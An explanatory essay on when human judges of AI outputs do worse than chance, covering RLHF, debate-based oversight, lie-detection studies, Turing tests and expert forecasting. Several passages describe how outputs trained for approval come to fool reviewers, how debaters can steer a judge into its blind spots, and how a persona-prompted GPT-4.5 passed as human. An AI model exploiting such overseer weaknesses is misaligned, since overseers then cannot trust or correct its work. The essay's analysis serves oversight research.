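# When human judges are worse than random at checking AI outputs

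## What does it mean for a judge to be worse than random?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. A person reads an answer and approves or rejects it, or reads two answers and picks the better one, and the verdict goes back into training or into a decision about whether to trust the system. People get some of these verdicts wrong. Most methods that use human judgement tolerate this, because they assume that the errors are noise: they fall in no particular direction, and with enough verdicts the right answer comes out ahead. A judge is worse than random when wrong outputs win approval more often than right ones. More verdicts from such a judge only make the wrong conclusion look firmer. ("Right" here means in agreement with the ground truth, the correct answer as someone has established it independently of the judge.)

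### Where the human judge comes in

The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, annotators state preferences between candidate answers to a prompt, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a stand-in for the annotators: it predicts how they would rate an answer they have never seen. The usual recipe, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j at

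P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

This formula treats preferences as a noisy reflection of some underlying strength. It allows for judges who disagree with each other or sometimes pick the weaker answer. But it estimates strength from what the judges tend to prefer, so if they tend to prefer wrong answers, wrong answers get higher scores.

RLHF depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do when a system writes code or proofs they cannot follow. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable, so even these methods depend on human judgement at some point. They remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated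 AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

One of these methods is debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, after which a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The verdict can then serve as a reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares such rewards with those from consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

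Debate lets the judge hear an opposing argument, but the judge still decides. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected debate to help judges who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out. These judges would reach better answers than they could alone. Judges who accept whatever supports their biases would become more biased. Irving and Askell guessed that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, and they thought it unclear which side people fall on.

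### The score of a judge who guesses

Chance level is the score of a judge who guesses without looking. It is simplest for paired choices, where the judge sees one right and one wrong answer in random order. Any guesser scores 50% on average, even one who always picks the left-hand answer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that paired comparisons are inherently balanced, so plain accuracy is a suitable measure. A judge who scores below 50%, by more than sampling error can explain, is favouring the wrong answer.

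Yes/no verdicts on single outputs are trickier, because the chance level depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are right. If half the outputs are right, every guesser again scores 50% on average. If 90% are right, a guesser who always says "correct" scores 90%, one who tosses a coin scores 50% on average, and one who rejects everything scores 10%. A guesser who approves a share q of outputs, when a share b are right, has an expected score of qb + (1 − q)(1 − b).

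Comparing raw accuracy with 50% can therefore mislead in both directions. In the same set, where 90% of outputs are right, a judge who approves 85% of the right outputs and 95% of the wrong ones scores 77%. That is well above 50%, although the judge is more likely to approve a wrong output than a right one. A stricter judge who approves 40% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones scores only 45%, which looks worse than a coin flip, yet this judge is four times as likely to approve a right output as a wrong one.

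Collot and colleagues give an example from practice in which two judges screened 1,000 AI responses, 83 of which violated a safety standard. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, even though Judge A's flags better separate violations from acceptable responses. A judge who never flagged anything would have been more accurate than either, at almost 92%.

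### Response bias and discrimination

The remedy is to look at right and wrong outputs separately. Discrimination is the approval rate for right outputs minus the approval rate for wrong ones. The latter is called the false approval rate, though papers often call it the false positive rate. A judge who guesses has a discrimination of zero, however lenient or strict. Discrimination is positive if a judge approves right outputs more often than wrong ones, and negative if the reverse is true. Statisticians call this measure Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing between judges, in the form of balanced accuracy, which rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

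Response bias is a general tendency to say "true" or "approve", whatever the judge is looking at. It is easy to mistake for poor discrimination. For example, in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of lie detection, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), people on average accepted 61% of truths and identified 47% of lies. The following table applies those rates to 100 truths and 100 lies.

| | Judge says "true" | Judge says "lie" |
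|---|---|---|
| 100 true statements | 61 | 39 |
| 100 lies | 53 | 47 |

These judges detect lies poorly, catching fewer than half of them (lower row), but they are still slightly better than random. They say "true" to 57% of all statements. Someone guessing "true" at that rate would accept 57% of the truths and catch 43% of the lies, and the judges do four percentage points better on each. Their discrimination is 0.61 − 0.53 = +0.08, and their accuracy on the balanced set is 54%. If fewer than about 21% of the statements were true, the same judges would score below 50% overall with the same ability to tell a truth from a lie.

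A noisy judge errs at random but still favours the right answer on average, so their discrimination is positive, though it may be small. An anti-correlated judge has negative discrimination, meaning they pick the worse of two outputs more than half the time. A majority vote makes noisy judges more accurate but anti-correlated judges less accurate. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI makes the same distinction for debate in the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A debate protocol can average out noise by sampling the judge often enough, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to use different questions.

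The sign of a judge's discrimination also determines whether the judge ranks AI systems in the right order. Collot and colleagues show that the difference between two systems' measured scores equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination. Suppose a judge approves 50% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, which is a discrimination of −0.20. A system that is right 80% of the time then earns 54% approval, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 58%. The worse system scores higher, and a larger sample would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

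A judge can make systematic errors without being worse than random, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight, but these errors may point in any direction. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people judged written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance with jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The size of this effect is partly due to selection, since they kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge. The manipulated side accused the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates and an innocent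 suspect in the other half, so the bias pulled towards the truth as often as away from it. Such a bias would make verdicts anti-correlated with the truth only where wrong answers came with more of this rhetoric than right ones.

### Below chance on what?

"People are worse than random at this" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

"Worse than random" may mean below chance overall, so that a judge's verdicts favour the wrong outputs across the full range the judge would ordinarily see. This is a strong claim, and a single score below 50% does not establish it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the judges in the main debate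 condition chose correctly. This figure does not measure how the general public would do, because the design called for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. It could also be due to chance, since each of the five conditions had about a hundred judges, and a group of that size guessing at random would land that far from 50% roughly one time in ten. The judges in the consultancy condition, who had the same balance of beliefs, started at 51.3%.

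Alternatively, the claim may concern an identifiable subset, such as one topic or one group of judges. In an example from the same study, the judge was the AI model Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters gave it either a true or a false general belief about each topic before it chose between the specific statements. Its accuracy before debate was 52% overall, but 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. An average near chance can therefore hide two strong tendencies that cancel out.

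A subset is identifiable only if someone can pick it out without knowing the answers, for example by subject, format or the judge's background. The set of all lies is not identifiable, because picking out the lies requires the ground truth. It also contains no truths, so it can't be used to measure how well a judge tells truths from lies. If subsets chosen using the answers counted, every fallible judge would be worse than random, because we could always choose the items they got wrong.

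Or the claim may be that people fall below chance only on outputs optimised to win their approval. Such a judge can still be decent at checking ordinary outputs. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a discrimination of +0.60. A system is then trained on this judge's approval until nearly all the wrong answers it still gives are ones the judge approves. The judge still approves 90% of the right answers but now approves, say, 98% of the wrong ones, so discrimination falls to −0.08. The judge's standards haven't changed, but the system has stopped giving most of the wrong answers the judge would reject.

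*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about safety research written by AI systems. Some of that research consists of tasks on which, the paper argues, human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an indirect test implies about a system's behaviour in real use. When AI systems are trained for approval, the remaining errors are increasingly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell observed that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

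Irving's post distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions that people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge once AI systems have trained against that judge. A judge who is wrong on 1% of natural questions will be wrong most of the time if trained debaters steer most of their questions into that 1%. Testing the judge on questions from ordinary use therefore cannot rule out this kind of failure. Collot and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their analysis, which assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one AI system to the next. A judge who fails on optimised outputs may still judge well nearly everywhere else, so the failure does not show that people are incompetent in general.

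### The information in a reversed judge

Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers only 20% of the time. Anyone who knows this can always choose the other answer and be right 80% of the time. The flip rate, η, is the probability that a label is the opposite of the true one, so inverting this judge's verdicts lowers η from 0.8 to 0.2.

Information theory makes the equivalence exact. On a balanced two-way question, a verdict that is right with probability p (whichever answer happens to be the correct one) carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where

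H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the uncertainty that remains after hearing it. H has the same value at 0.2 and at 0.8, so both judges supply about 0.28 bits per verdict. At p = 0.5 the remaining uncertainty is a full bit and the verdict is worthless. The people in the lie-detection table, who are right 54% of the time, supply about 0.005 bits. That is nearly sixty times less than the judge who is usually wrong.

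Crowdsourcing theorists study how to extract correct labels from many unreliable workers, and some of their terms reflect this symmetry. *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing* (Schmidt and Zdeborová, 2018) calls workers who answer at random "spammers" and workers who strongly track the truth "hammers". Adversaries, who strongly track the opposite of the truth, also count as hammers.

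All of this depends on somebody knowing that the judge is wrong more often than right, and usually nobody does. Finding out requires some ground truth, because the verdicts alone don't show it. A judge who is right 20% of the time leaves the same record of choices as a judge who is right 80% of the time on questions with the opposite answers. Someone who thinks these two possibilities equally likely gains nothing from the verdicts, since following them and inverting them both give an even chance of being right. Someone who is 90% sure that the judge is right only 20% of the time can invert the verdicts and expect to be right 74% of the time.

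Ground truth tends to be missing. Irving and Askell pointed out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because if one existed, developers would train on it directly. Experimenters can measure judges on questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to questions without them. Under Irving's post, a reader asked how anyone could verify a bound on human error by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. A respondent said that larger and more expert teams with more time could supply better answers in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance for human error until it starts to obstruct useful work and then lower it slightly, an option the respondent considered less than amazing.

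The other difficulty is that judges are rarely worse than random on every kind of case. For the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, inverting every verdict would lower accuracy from 52% to 48%, while inverting only the verdicts given under a false belief would raise accuracy in that group from 13% to 87%, and overall accuracy to 89%. The experimenters could pick out those verdicts because they had planted the beliefs and knew which were false. One can ask an ordinary human judge what they believe, but sorting the false beliefs from the true ones takes the same knowledge that the judge was there to supply. When outputs are optimised for approval, the pattern of errors may also change. Inverting the verdicts changes what the system is rewarded for, so the next round of training would produce different outputs, and a correction that suited the old ones might be wrong for the new ones.

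## Do people judge lies and fakes worse than chance?

On average, people do not judge lies worse than chance. In hundreds of experiments, researchers have gotten people to lie or tell the truth, usually recorded them, and asked judges which they were doing. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 reports of these experiments, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges averaged 54% correct, slightly better than guessing. In a typical experiment, 41 judges heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute each. The judges had no training or lie-detecting equipment and relied only on the speaker's words and manner.

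Individual experiments vary around this average. Of the 292 groups of judges who gave true-or-lie verdicts, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%. A little under a quarter averaged 50% or less. Much of this variation is luck, since the extreme results come from experiments with few verdicts, and results approach 54% as the number of verdicts grows. But Bond and DePaulo estimated that even with unlimited judges, the group averages would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If those averages follow a bell curve, roughly one group in five would still be below 50%. This remaining variation includes luck in which speakers each research team recorded, and the choice of speakers matters a great deal.

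Judges did not score clearly below chance in any of the broad conditions in the meta-analysis. Those who watched video without sound scored about 50.5%, compared with 54% for those who could also hear the speaker. Judges who saw only the speaker's body did slightly worse than guessing, by 0.15 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only nine groups. Bond and DePaulo treated it as a failure to detect lies, much like the result for judges who saw only the face.

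### Accuracy depends on the share of lies

Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths, although everyday conversation contains far fewer lies. The judges accepted 61% of truths but caught only 47% of lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind, using truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they are told unless something prompts them to doubt it.

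The dependence is easy to work out from the averages. If a share s of the statements are lies, expected accuracy is

0.61(1 − s) + 0.47s = 0.61 − 0.14s.

That gives about 60% when one statement in ten is a lie, 54% when half are, and 48% when nine in ten are. The last figure looks worse than random, but at every mix the judges still score four points more than a guesser who says "true" as often as they do. (The formula assumes that people don't grow more suspicious as lies become more common, which they might.)

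The same caution applies to the 47% for lies alone. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, groups that caught more lies tended to accept fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo concluded that the groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

In *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* (Wissing and Reinhard, 2017), 207 people in Germany watched 14 short videos of job candidates, half of whom were lying about a job they claimed to have held. The judges identified only 35.75% of the lies, significantly below the 50% expected by chance. But they believed 65% of the truths and 64% of the lies, so their discrimination was about +0.01, and their overall accuracy of 50.4% was indistinguishable from guessing. People who scored high on detachment, a tendency to withdraw from others, caught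 more lies and accepted fewer truths. Both differences vanished once the researchers controlled for how often each person said "true".

Accuracy on lies can fall much further without any reversal. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, cites experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so they catch almost none of the lies. They would presumably believe a real fellow participant just as readily, so their ability to tell lies from truths would again be near zero. Levine, who developed truth-default theory, writes on his website that in his own research people have always judged more than half of the messages honest.

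### Experiments with reversed verdicts

Two experiments did find judges believing lies more often than truths.

Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, tested whether some people are better lie detectors when they cannot understand the words. They played psychology students in Sydney 12 recordings of people speaking German, seven lies and five truths. After the researchers excluded three fluent German speakers, the remaining 123 students averaged 45.4% accuracy, significantly below 50% (t = −3.47, p < 0.001). The uneven mix of lies and truths does not explain this, because someone guessing at random but answering "true" as often as the students did would have scored just over 50%. The reported averages imply that the students believed about 43% of the truths and 53% of the lies.

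Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) studied lies about future actions in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*. They gave 19 students ten minutes to plan an errand in the university library. Nine were to fetch a book and a periodical, and ten were to steal them and prepare a cover story. An assistant stopped each student on the way, and an interviewer asked what they had planned to do. Some had to describe the plan in order and others in reverse, which is supposed to make lying harder. In the first of two experiments, 145 people recruited online watched all 19 interviews and judged each one.

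Observers' accuracy was below 50% for both truth-tellers and liars in both kinds of interview. Fenn and colleagues did not test these figures against chance, but the spread they report between observers allows a rough check. Three of the four averages are five or more standard errors below 50%. The exception is truth-tellers describing their plans in order, whom observers believed 47% of the time.

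The table sets these results beside the job-interview study.

| Experiment | Judges | Recordings per judge | Truths believed | Lies believed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wissing and Reinhard | 207 | 14 | 65% | 64% | +0.01 |
| Law and colleagues, German speakers | 123 | 12 | 43% | 53% | −0.10 |
| Fenn and colleagues, plans told in order | 145 | 10 | 47% | 64% | −0.17 |
| Fenn and colleagues, plans told backwards | 145 | 9 | 37% | 60% | −0.23 |

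Fenn and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of judging statements about future events. But difficulty alone would push judges towards 50%. To score below that, they need to notice a real difference between liars and truth-tellers and interpret it backwards.

### Speakers whose manner misleads

The cause seems to lie in the speakers. In Fenn and colleagues' second experiment, 84 new observers watched the same interviews and rated the students' behaviour, without being asked who was lying. They rated the truth-tellers as thinking harder than the liars (4.2 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale), more anxious (4.0 against 3.3), and less confident and convincing. In this small group, the honest students looked more like the popular idea of a liar. The liars may also have had an easy task, since they too were on their way to the library and could build a cover story around that.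 The liars rated their own truthfulness in the interview at 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (everything was a lie) to 7 (everything was true).

Law and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They calculated how consistently their test measured each judge's ability and each speaker's detectability, meaning the share of judges who got that speaker right. On a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency), reliability was 0.15 for judges' ability and 0.94 for speakers' detectability. A student judge who did well on some recordings was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well on the others, but the students largely agreed on each recording. Nearly 70% of them judged the easiest recording correctly, and fewer than 19% the hardest.

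The researchers' test of the 45.4% score treats the students as the sample. It shows that similar students would probably also score below 50% on these 12 recordings, but not how they would do on 12 others. If we treat the recordings as the sample, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so chance could easily explain the 4.6-point shortfall. In a follow-up, Law and colleagues had 117 German speakers judge 18 recordings, only three of which had appeared in the first study. The German speakers averaged 55.7%, significantly above chance by the same kind of test. Understanding the language may have helped them, but the change of recordings could explain the difference just as well. If we treat the recordings as the sample, this result is not clearly different from 50% either.

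Levine calls speakers "matched" when they seem as honest as they are, such as shifty liars and honest people who look honest. Mismatched speakers include smooth liars and awkward people telling the truth. Law and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain their low score. They cite an earlier experiment that sorted speakers by how honest they looked, in which judges were more accurate on matched speakers. Levine et al. (2021) write in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* that a mismatched speaker can systematically hold judges well below chance. A researcher could therefore deliberately get below-chance results by recording many people and keeping only the mismatched ones.

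Experiments with few speakers may find accuracy below chance by accident, because they happen to include speakers who are often misjudged. Levine et al. cite an estimate that accuracy varies about seven times as much between speakers as between judges. They then simulated experiments by sampling from an unusually large dataset. In it, 50 people had each answered eight questions, lying on about half, and had judged one another's answers. Accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between judges and 8 points between speakers. If the speakers follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them were misjudged more often than not. The simulated experiments with few speakers gave unstable results. Adding judges does not fix this, because they all judge the same unrepresentative speakers. Fenn and colleagues collected over 2,700 verdicts, but on just 19 people.

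So the reversals are probably real for these recordings, but we can learn little from them about how people judge liars in general. In the previous section's terms, they are reversals on an unidentifiable subset, since nobody can tell which speakers are mismatched without knowing who lied.

### Does distrust reverse people's judgement?

One research team has reported a reversal that it attributes to the judges' state of mind. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) asked 93 students to watch eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of these people had stolen it. One group squinted while watching, which was meant to induce distrust, and the other opened their eyes wide, meant to induce trust. Both groups then rated how deceptive each person seemed, from 1 to 7.

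The wide-eyed group rated liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers, 4.22 against 3.27. The squinting group rated truth-tellers as more deceptive, 4.15 against 3.27 for liars, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent video of someone lying or telling the truth about a film. Students who squinted rated truth-tellers at 5.31 and liars at 3.19, a larger reversal. Students who opened their eyes wide or had no instructions showed no clear difference. Stel and colleagues attribute part of the effect to distrustful people relying more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

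Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising truths, but he doubts the reversal. In earlier experiments, suspicion lowered accuracy on truths and raised it on lies, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. He also argues that the proposed mechanism could not produce a reversal, because behaviours such as averted eyes and blinking are on average unrelated to lying. Relying on them should bring judges closer to chance. Judges would fall far below chance only if these behaviours were strong signs of honesty or the speakers were highly unusual.

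Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer that the earlier experiments studied suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, whereas distrust is a negative expectation about them. They also note that one of the mistaken beliefs is the opposite of what research suggests. People think liars move their hands more, not less, and 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements. Levine cites a 2005 training experiment as evidence that teaching people the wrong signs does not push them below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite the same experiment as an earlier case of below-chance accuracy.

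Levine is right that the mechanism looks too weak, because a belief that roughly a quarter of participants mentioned, about one modest sign of lying, could hardly reverse judgements by one or two standard deviations. Stel and van Dijk stress that it explains only part of the effect. But unusual speakers cannot be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, both groups watched the same eight videos, and the wide-eyed group told liars from truth-tellers quite well. If the speakers had just been mismatched, they should have misled that group too.

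The first experiment's averages give a stronger reason for doubt. Squinting was supposed to make students more distrustful, but across all eight videos the students who squinted rated people as no more deceptive than the wide-eyed students did (about 3.7 in both groups). They were harsher on truth-tellers and more lenient towards liars, and it is hard to see why distrust would cause that leniency. In the second experiment squinting did raise the average rating, but each combination of instruction and speaker type had only around nine students. The same team found the reversal twice with different videos, which makes it somewhat more credible. But until another group repeats it with many more speakers, it is weak evidence that a distrustful overseer would judge worse than one who guesses.

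### Telling AI from human

Experiments on AI-made content ask judges whether a person or a machine produced something, while lie-detection experiments ask whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Both tasks differ from checking whether an answer is correct, since an honest person can be mistaken and a machine that passes for human can be right. Someone checking an answer may also be able to look up a fact or redo a calculation. Levine argues that people detect lies much better than laboratory results suggest when they can compare a statement with evidence and context. Worse-than-chance results on lies or AI-made content show that appearances can mislead people badly, but they do not establish that people would approve wrong answers more often than right ones.

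The clearest case of judges doing worse than chance comes from a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with both at once. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Response bias cannot explain this, because the judge had to choose one of the two and exactly one was human.

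The result depended on the machine, however. Judges took LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time when it had the same prompt, which was not significantly different from chance. They took GPT-4o without the persona prompt for the human only 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. So people were worse than random at recognising other people only when they faced a capable system with instructions to seem human, much as judges of lies are worse than random when they face a skilled liar.

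People can judge AI-generated faces worse than chance even when nobody has told the system to deceive. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 people photographs of White faces, half of them real and half AI-generated. Participants judged 66% of the AI faces to be human but only 51% of the real ones, a discrimination score of −0.15, which is below chance. Those who made the most errors were also the most confident. The faces did differ in usable ways, because a machine-learning model could sort them with high accuracy using the facial attributes people had misread. The researchers attribute the effect to image generators having been trained mostly on White faces, so it may not extend to faces in general.

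The reversal is smaller for text, but it appears across more varied material. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT imitating that poet. Readers classified 46.6% correctly, significantly below chance, which on a balanced set means a discrimination of about −0.07. The researchers used ten poets and did not pick out the best imitations, so the result does not depend on a few convincing fakes. The five poems that readers least often judged to be human-written were all by human poets.

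## Do experts predict outcomes worse than chance?

Predicting whether an idea will work resembles checking an AI system's output more than spotting a fake face does, because the judge has to assess substance and someone can later establish the ground truth by experiment. Experts often predict badly, but mostly by doing little better than guessing or by misjudging the size of an effect. There is much weaker evidence that they favour the wrong answer.

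### Which research idea will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI researchers could pick the better of two methods with the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The better method was the one that won on more benchmarks. They took each pair of methods and its results from a single conference paper, left the results out of the descriptions, and paid students to check the test questions. This gave 1,585 test pairs.

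Wen and colleagues tested 25 researchers on 45 pairs from five topics in natural language processing, with five researchers per topic. Most of them (68%) had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 older pairs, and that could look up papers, scored 64.4%.

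The headline figure of 48.9% is 22 out of 45, and random guessing would give about 22 or 23. The 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 64%, so the result is no evidence that researchers favour the worse idea, though it doesn't rule out a moderate tendency to do so.

The 60.0% isn't evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues picked the best researcher on each topic by their score on these same pairs. If all 25 people had guessed independently, picking the top scorer on each topic afterwards would have given about 69%. The researchers' answers were not independent, which lowers that benchmark somewhat. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with nearly 69% for five people tossing coins, since each person's vote counts towards the majority. The researchers apparently shared some opinions about what works, but those opinions didn't help them on these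 pairs.

The model got 29 of the 45 right, which is only borderline evidence of skill. Its 77% accuracy on the full test set is much stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs challenging, and the model did worse on them than on other pairs, so the researchers might also do better on typical pairs.

The descriptions do contain usable information. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* describes a similar test with 11,488 pairs, in which small models trained on past outcomes scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. People can beat chance on a related task. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that 171 neuroscientists scored 63.4% on a test of predicting findings, against 81.4% for AI models. Wen and colleagues say that task was easier because it involved telling a real abstract from a copy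 with altered results.

Random guessing would score 25% in Wen and colleagues' study, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. Some AI scores below 50% are therefore not worse than random. GPT-4.1 without the extra training, for example, scored 38.8% on 600 pairs when it could read only the abstracts of related papers.

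### Pairs on which the impressive idea failed

Wen and colleagues also selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost. They don't report the human score in their text, but they write that the complexity often misled people but not their model.

Even a very low human score on these pairs would not show that people tend to prefer the worse idea, because selecting the pairs requires knowing which idea lost. Someone who always picks the more mathematical idea would score 0% on these pairs and 100% on pairs where the mathematical idea won. Since the researchers' majority got 22 of all 45 pairs right, a low score on these pairs would also imply a higher score on the rest. If it got only 5 of 15 such pairs right, it must have got 17 of the other 30 right.

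A fair test would include every pair in which one idea is clearly more mathematical, whether that idea won or lost. If researchers prefer the more mathematical idea and it loses more often than it wins, they are worse than random on these pairs, which anyone can identify in advance. Wen and colleagues made this comparison for their model, which was 79.7% accurate when the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% accurate when it lost, so complexity influenced its predictions only modestly.

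### An average with the wrong sign

A better-known failure of expert prediction concerns AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers chose 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

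The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts forecasting 38%.

All these forecasts concern a single quantity, the average effect of AI tools in one setting. Getting its sign wrong is like getting one true-or-false question wrong, however many forecasters share the same optimism. To show that people are worse than random, researchers would need to find that they get most of a varied set of questions wrong or rank cases in the wrong order.

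A forecaster can get the direction of every effect wrong and still rank the effects correctly. Suppose AI makes three tasks 10%, 20% and 30% slower, and a programmer expects it to make them 30%, 20% and 10% faster. The programmer correctly expects AI to do best on the first task and worst on the third. Shifting every forecast by 40 percentage points would make them all exact, but shifting forecasts by the same amount can't correct a reversed ranking.

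In METR's trial, forecast and actual task times correlated at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so the programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. This doesn't show whether they knew which tasks AI would help with most, which matters more for deciding when to use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examined this using data from a later METR experiment. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmers' expectations matched which group benefited more, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

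Optimism can still lead to bad decisions. A manager who approves AI for every task will usually be wrong if AI slows most of them down. These errors come from response bias, and the manager's discrimination is zero because approving every task doesn't separate the tasks AI speeds up from the ones it slows down.

The later experiment also suggests that AI now saves programmers time on average instead of slowing them down. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The forecast that AI would save time, which was wrong in early 2025, was therefore probably right a year later,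 even if the forecasters hadn't become any better at predicting.

Technical workers may still exaggerate how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

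### Forecasts of many outcomes

Much of the experts' poor reputation comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from political and economic experts in the 1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that 284 experts had done little better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts gave probabilities, and the usual scores for probability forecasts penalise overconfidence heavily. One such score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. On a two-way question, always saying 50% gives an average error of 0.25. Someone who is always certain and is right 60% of the time has a worse average error, 0.40, even though they favour the right outcome more often than not.

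Experiments that test many treatments at once show more directly whether experts can rank outcomes. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) compared dozens of programmes for getting gym members to exercise more. About 45% significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but impartial judges, including professors and practitioners of behavioural science, could not predict which would work best. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy But Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022) quotes the researchers as finding "no robust correlations" between forecast and actual effects and saying the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic.

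These experts were right that the programmes would help on average, but the correlation between their rankings and the results was near zero, which is what guessing would produce. This may not be entirely the experts' fault, because if many programmes had similar true effects, chance would have determined much of their order in the results.

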